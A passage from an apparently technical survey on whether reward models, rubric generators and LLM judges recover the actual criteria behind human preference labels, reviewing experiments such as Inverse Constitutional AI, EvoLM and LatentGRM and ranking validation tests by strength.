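where $z_x$, $z_y$ and $z_{y'}$ are the features of the prompt and the two responses. The left side concerns a pair nobody has labelled. The right side is an average over existing pairs with the same features. A researcher can then estimate the effect of completeness by finding pairs that differ in completeness but not in length.

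In the 20-pair example no such pairs exist, so positivity fails. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a similar example, in which complete but succinct answers are rare because complete answers tend to need elaboration. Sufficiency can fail as well. If annotators care about correctness and the features omit it, the model attributes their preferences to whatever tends to accompany correctness. The result also takes the features as given, whereas methods like VPL and LPC have to learn theirs, and a learned feature can mix two causes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that data from several settings might identify the causes under weaker assumptions.

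Even a near-failure of positivity harms reward models. An experiment on UltraFeedback labelled pairs using a reward that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. It varied the correlation between the two features in training and tested ordinary Bradley–Terry models, which did not receive the feature scores.

| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
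|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation in the test | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Accuracy, negative correlation in the test | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

Pairs with a negative correlation are probably harder in themselves, because the two features often conflict. Even the model trained without any correlation is less accurate on them. The fall along the bottom row, from 64.5% to 57.8%, is therefore a better measure of the damage, which barely shows in the top row. The correlation is 0.63 in the full UltraFeedback dataset, so accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which several latent-criteria methods report, would be a poor way to detect that a model had confused the two features.

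A model can also recover the wrong criteria when people choose their own prompts. In one of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's examples, medical experts ask about niche topics and also prefer technical answers. A model given only the prompt would learn that niche questions call for jargon, and would give a worried patient an answer that is too technical. Rubric generators that use only the prompt are particularly exposed to this risk.

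A simulation of this problem used HH-RLHF with added labels that judge each pair by both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models received the user's objective as an input. When every helpfulness-minded user wrote one type of prompt and every harmlessness-minded user wrote the other, accuracy on the reverse combinations fell to just below 55% for all three model designs. Breaking the link between users and prompts improved all three. A design that discouraged the model from encoding the type of prompt helped further, but it could not make up for combinations that never occurred.

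### Readable criteria from existing data

Two methods try to recover readable criteria from ordinary preference datasets, and their validation goes beyond a single accuracy figure. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) searches for the short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original labels as possible. A model first proposes principles to explain each choice. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has the model vote on every pair under each principle. The principles with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect votes form the "constitution".

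Reproducing ordinary labels is a weak test of a constitution, because a good model agrees with most people anyway. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o did about as well with no constitution as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every label. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels when asked to choose the better output, and with 66% when it followed a constitution extracted from 65 other reversed pairs. The improvement must have come from the principles, because GPT-4o's default choices mostly contradicted the reversed labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a failure to reproduce labels can also mean that the judge cannot follow the principles. Claude models followed them better than GPT-3.5-Turbo but less well than GPT-4o.

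There is less evidence for the constitutions for individuals and groups. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users with 9 and 12 labels and tested them on those same labels. If 100 arbitrary principles each matched a label half the time, about two would match at least eight of nine labels by chance.

The PRISM experiment used 30 pairs in which participants from one region had preferred Mistral-7b's answer to another model's. The resulting constitutions favoured concise answers. But because every preferred answer came from Mistral-7b, any consistent feature of its answers would fit all 30 labels, whether or not participants chose them for it. One could check whether the same participants also prefer the more concise answer when neither comes from Mistral-7b.

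Findeis and colleagues write that several constitutions may explain the data equally well, and that they cannot validate whether annotators used any of them. For example, in their search for biases, the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the Chatbot Arena choices to which it applied and 57.7% on PRISM. Few annotators can have been looking for excessive length, but they may have wanted completeness and accepted the length that came with it.

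Movva and colleagues start from the responses instead of the labels. Their method turns the difference between two responses into an embedding, then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference with a few of 32 learned features. A language model names the features, and a regression estimates how each affects a response's chance of being chosen. The features alone show what a dataset could reveal about preferences, since a feature on which the responses never differ cannot predict a choice. PRISM's responses, drawn independently from 21 models, differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment asks one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ more in content. Examining the features is in effect a check on positivity, and a developer can do it before paying for labels.

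The regression controls for length, which is a sensible way to look for other criteria that matter. This works to the extent that the data contain responses of similar length that differ in other ways. If longer responses were always more complete, controlling for length would also remove the effect of completeness.

Movva and colleagues validated the features in three ways:

- The features predicted preferences with an AUC of 0.672 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), against 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. That is about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.
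- They compared the features with explanations that Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices, which the method never saw. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation matched any of the four features active for that pair. It did for 60.4% of explanations, against 33.3% for four random inactive features.
- Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 predictive features. They found all of them interpretable and 41 of them helpful.

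The second result is the most relevant to this question because it uses evidence about the annotator other than the label, but its control could be stricter. An active feature is one on which the two responses differ, and people naturally mention differences when they explain a choice. Comparing active features that predict the choice with active features that don't would show whether the method finds people's reasons or only differences between the responses.

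The method can also miss criteria that people used. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. On the remaining questions, a factual error could still sway an annotator without any feature to represent it. Movva and colleagues also point out that a model can learn a feature that did not cause people's choices. When they relabelled the Chatbot Arena examples in which users had voted against refusals, the resulting model's safety score on RewardBench 2 rose by 37%, so refusal affected what the model learned whether or not it was the reason for the votes.

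### A rubric that contains the answer

EvoLM's generator had no human labels to explain, but its rubrics show what a reward for separating responses can produce. In one maths example from Li and colleagues, the trained generator puts 80% of the rubric's weight on a single criterion, which includes the phrase "the correct maximum area of 144, derived from the given perimeter of 48". The number is right, since the largest rectangle with that perimeter is a 12-by-12 square. With the answer in the rubric, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters can look for 144 instead of following the argument.

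This criterion is closer to an answer than a standard. "Reaches the correct maximum" would also work for a perimeter of 40, where the answer is 100, but "144" would reward an error there. On the original problem, both criteria favor the same responses whenever the correctness of the final number determines the preference, so no preference pair for that prompt can distinguish them. Both differ from a third standard, sound reasoning. Li and colleagues describe the change as a move from proof verification to answer checking, and a response that reached 144 by a faulty argument would still receive most of the marks.

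The example reflects a wider trend. Across 100 evaluation prompts, the share of criteria that contain a specific expected value rose from 6.9% before training to 19.3% after. The share with checkable constraints, such as a required keyword, rose from 7.7% to 20.3%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the margin reward, which favours concrete criteria over abstract ones. Concrete criteria are useful for scoring responses as long as the generator solves the problem correctly. But a rubric that includes the expected answer mixes a standard with a fact, so a reader who wants to know what someone valued has to work out which standard the fact stands for.

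### Agreement with experts

Li and colleagues also compared EvoLM's rubrics with expert-written rubrics for HealthBench (medical conversations) and ResearchQA (research questions). GPT-4.1 graded responses against the expert rubrics to produce a reference ranking. Qwen3-1.7B then scored the same responses under rubrics from three generators. The table gives the share of response pairs ranked as in the reference, first for all pairs and then only for those with a clear gap in the expert-rubric score.

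| Rubrics from | HealthBench, all | HealthBench, clear gap | ResearchQA, all | ResearchQA, clear gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 58.4 | 59.0 | 59.3 | 68.7 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 53.0 | 55.0 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 51.0 | 65.3 |

EvoLM's rubrics did best in every column, on subjects outside the generator's training. The paper's claim that their advantage widens on clear gaps holds for only one of the four comparisons, where their lead over untrained Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA grows from 2.1 to 9.7 points. The other three leads shrink, and the lead over GPT-4.1 on ResearchQA shrinks the most, from 8.3 to 3.4 points.

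These results are weaker evidence than Li and colleagues suggest that the training learns transferable evaluation structure, because agreement is not far above the 50% that guessing would give and the test compares rankings rather than criteria. Two rubrics can produce similar rankings for different reasons. For example, if experts' criteria reward thorough answers and EvoLM's reward long ones, the rankings will often coincide. Ranking the same responses by length alone would give a useful baseline. A better test would be for a medically trained reader to match the criteria in the two rubrics one by one and count how many of the experts' criteria the generator had found.

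### Giving the rubrics to other judges

A rubric that contains only phrases that happen to move one judge's scores should be less useful to another judge. Li and colleagues trained EvoLM's rubric generator with Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, then used three other judges to compare its rubrics with those from the untrained generator. On RewardBench 2, scores in the Ties domain changed so much that the other five domains are best averaged separately.

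| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Without Ties | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2 → 46.0 | 29.5 → 43.9 | 36.6 → 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 → 62.4 | 43.6 → 58.4 | 49.3 → 63.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.5 → 43.9 | 42.1 → 41.2 | 37.9 → 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 → 28.7 | 29.3 → 30.0 | 22.2 → 35.8 |

The rubrics transfer very well within the Qwen family. The larger judge gained even more than the one used in training, so the gains do not depend only on the weaknesses of a tiny model. Results outside the family are mixed. OLMo's gain on RewardBench 2 comes entirely from Ties, and its accuracy on maths fell from 57.7% to 54.0%, which is odd if the rubrics help mainly by giving the judge the answer. Mistral improved a lot on JudgeBench but stayed well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may come from fewer tied scores.

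One explanation is that the generator and the Qwen judges share habits of reading and writing. Another is that OLMo and Mistral are worse at following detailed rubrics of any kind. Giving all four judges the same human-written rubrics would help to distinguish these explanations. If a judge improved with the human rubrics but not with EvoLM's, that would suggest shared habits. Neither outcome would show that people used EvoLM's criteria, because a competent judge can apply a criterion, such as looking for 144, whether or not people used it.

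### Changing one criterion

A more direct way to test whether a criterion matters to a judgement is to change only that criterion. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, did this with LatentGRM, a judge that replaces its written evaluation with a short sequence of vectors, each a weighted mixture of word embeddings. The sequences are about nine times shorter than the written evaluations, and judging is six to seven times faster. With a majority vote of five, the 8B version averaged 69.0% on eight sets of comparisons, against 68.1% for a judge that writes its evaluation out.

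LatentGRM receives the rubric as an input, so its latent vectors represent the evaluation rather than unknown criteria, but its tests are still worth copying. For 398 pairs from RewardBench, another model wrote two edited versions of one criterion, one that favoured a chosen response and one that changed only the wording, not the meaning. The first edit shifted the judge's log-odds towards the chosen response by 4.58 on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by nearly 100. Rewording had a much smaller effect.

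The judge could see the edited rubric throughout, so the vectors might have contributed nothing. Yuan and colleagues therefore put the original rubric back in the prompt and inserted the vectors the judge had produced under the edited one. The log-odds still moved by 2.75, which changes the odds by a factor of about 16, so the vectors pass on information that depends on the criterion. These averages don't show how many verdicts changed, since the log-odds could shift a lot without changing the verdict if the judge had strongly favoured one response.

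In a second test, a separate network reconstructed the written evaluation from the vectors. On 607 examples with nearly 10,000 criteria, it scored 98.9 out of 100 (macro-F1) at recovering whether each criterion was met, partly met or not met. A network given the rubric and responses but no vectors scored 40.2. However, the vectors in this test came from an encoder that was given a teacher model's written evaluation, so the result shows that the format can hold an assessment of every criterion, but not that LatentGRM's own vectors do. Running the same network on the judge's own vectors, before and after an edit, would show whether the assessment of the edited criterion changes while the others stay the same.

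### Ranking the tests

These tests differ in how much they can establish about people. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Test | What success rules out | What can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new labels from the same source | Criteria unrelated to people's choices | Anything that usually accompanies the real criterion |
| Transfer to other judges or data | Quirks of one judge or one dataset | Anything that accompanies the real criterion there too |
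| Agreement with annotators' explanations | Criteria that annotators never mention | Reasons that people supply after the fact |
| Changing one feature of a response and asking people again | Features with no effect of their own | Other features that the edit changed by accident |

Prediction ranks last among these tests because so many criteria pass it. On most pairs, C2's models could write a rubric supporting either verdict. Transfer to another judge adds little evidence about the criteria people used, since the new judge is only applying the same criterion. Transfer to data with different correlations is a harder test. In the UltraFeedback experiment, accuracy looked almost unaffected on familiar pairs but fell by up to ten points when the correlation reversed.

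Annotators' explanations deserve more weight because they come from the people who made the judgements, though psychologists have long found that people describe their own reasoning poorly. Records of behaviour could catch some of the errors in these explanations. *PERSONAJUDGE* logs what evaluators inspected and for how long, and an evaluator who never opened the second half of a response is very unlikely to have chosen it for being complete.

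Editing a criterion in a judge's prompt, as Yuan and colleagues did, shows what the judge relied on. The equivalent for people is to edit the responses. To separate length from completeness, a researcher could write four answers to one question: short and complete, long and complete, short and incomplete, and long and incomplete. Of the six possible pairs, only the long complete answer against the short incomplete one fails to separate the two criteria, and ordinary data contain many pairs of that kind. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call for this sort of targeted data collection instead of passive collection.

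The editing is difficult because padding an answer can make it duller as well as longer. The study would therefore need a control edit that changes the text but neither feature, like Yuan and colleagues' reworded criterion. The experiment can also test only the criteria that someone has thought to vary. Researchers could find candidates with methods like those of Findeis and colleagues and Movva and colleagues, then use new choices by the same annotators to decide between them.
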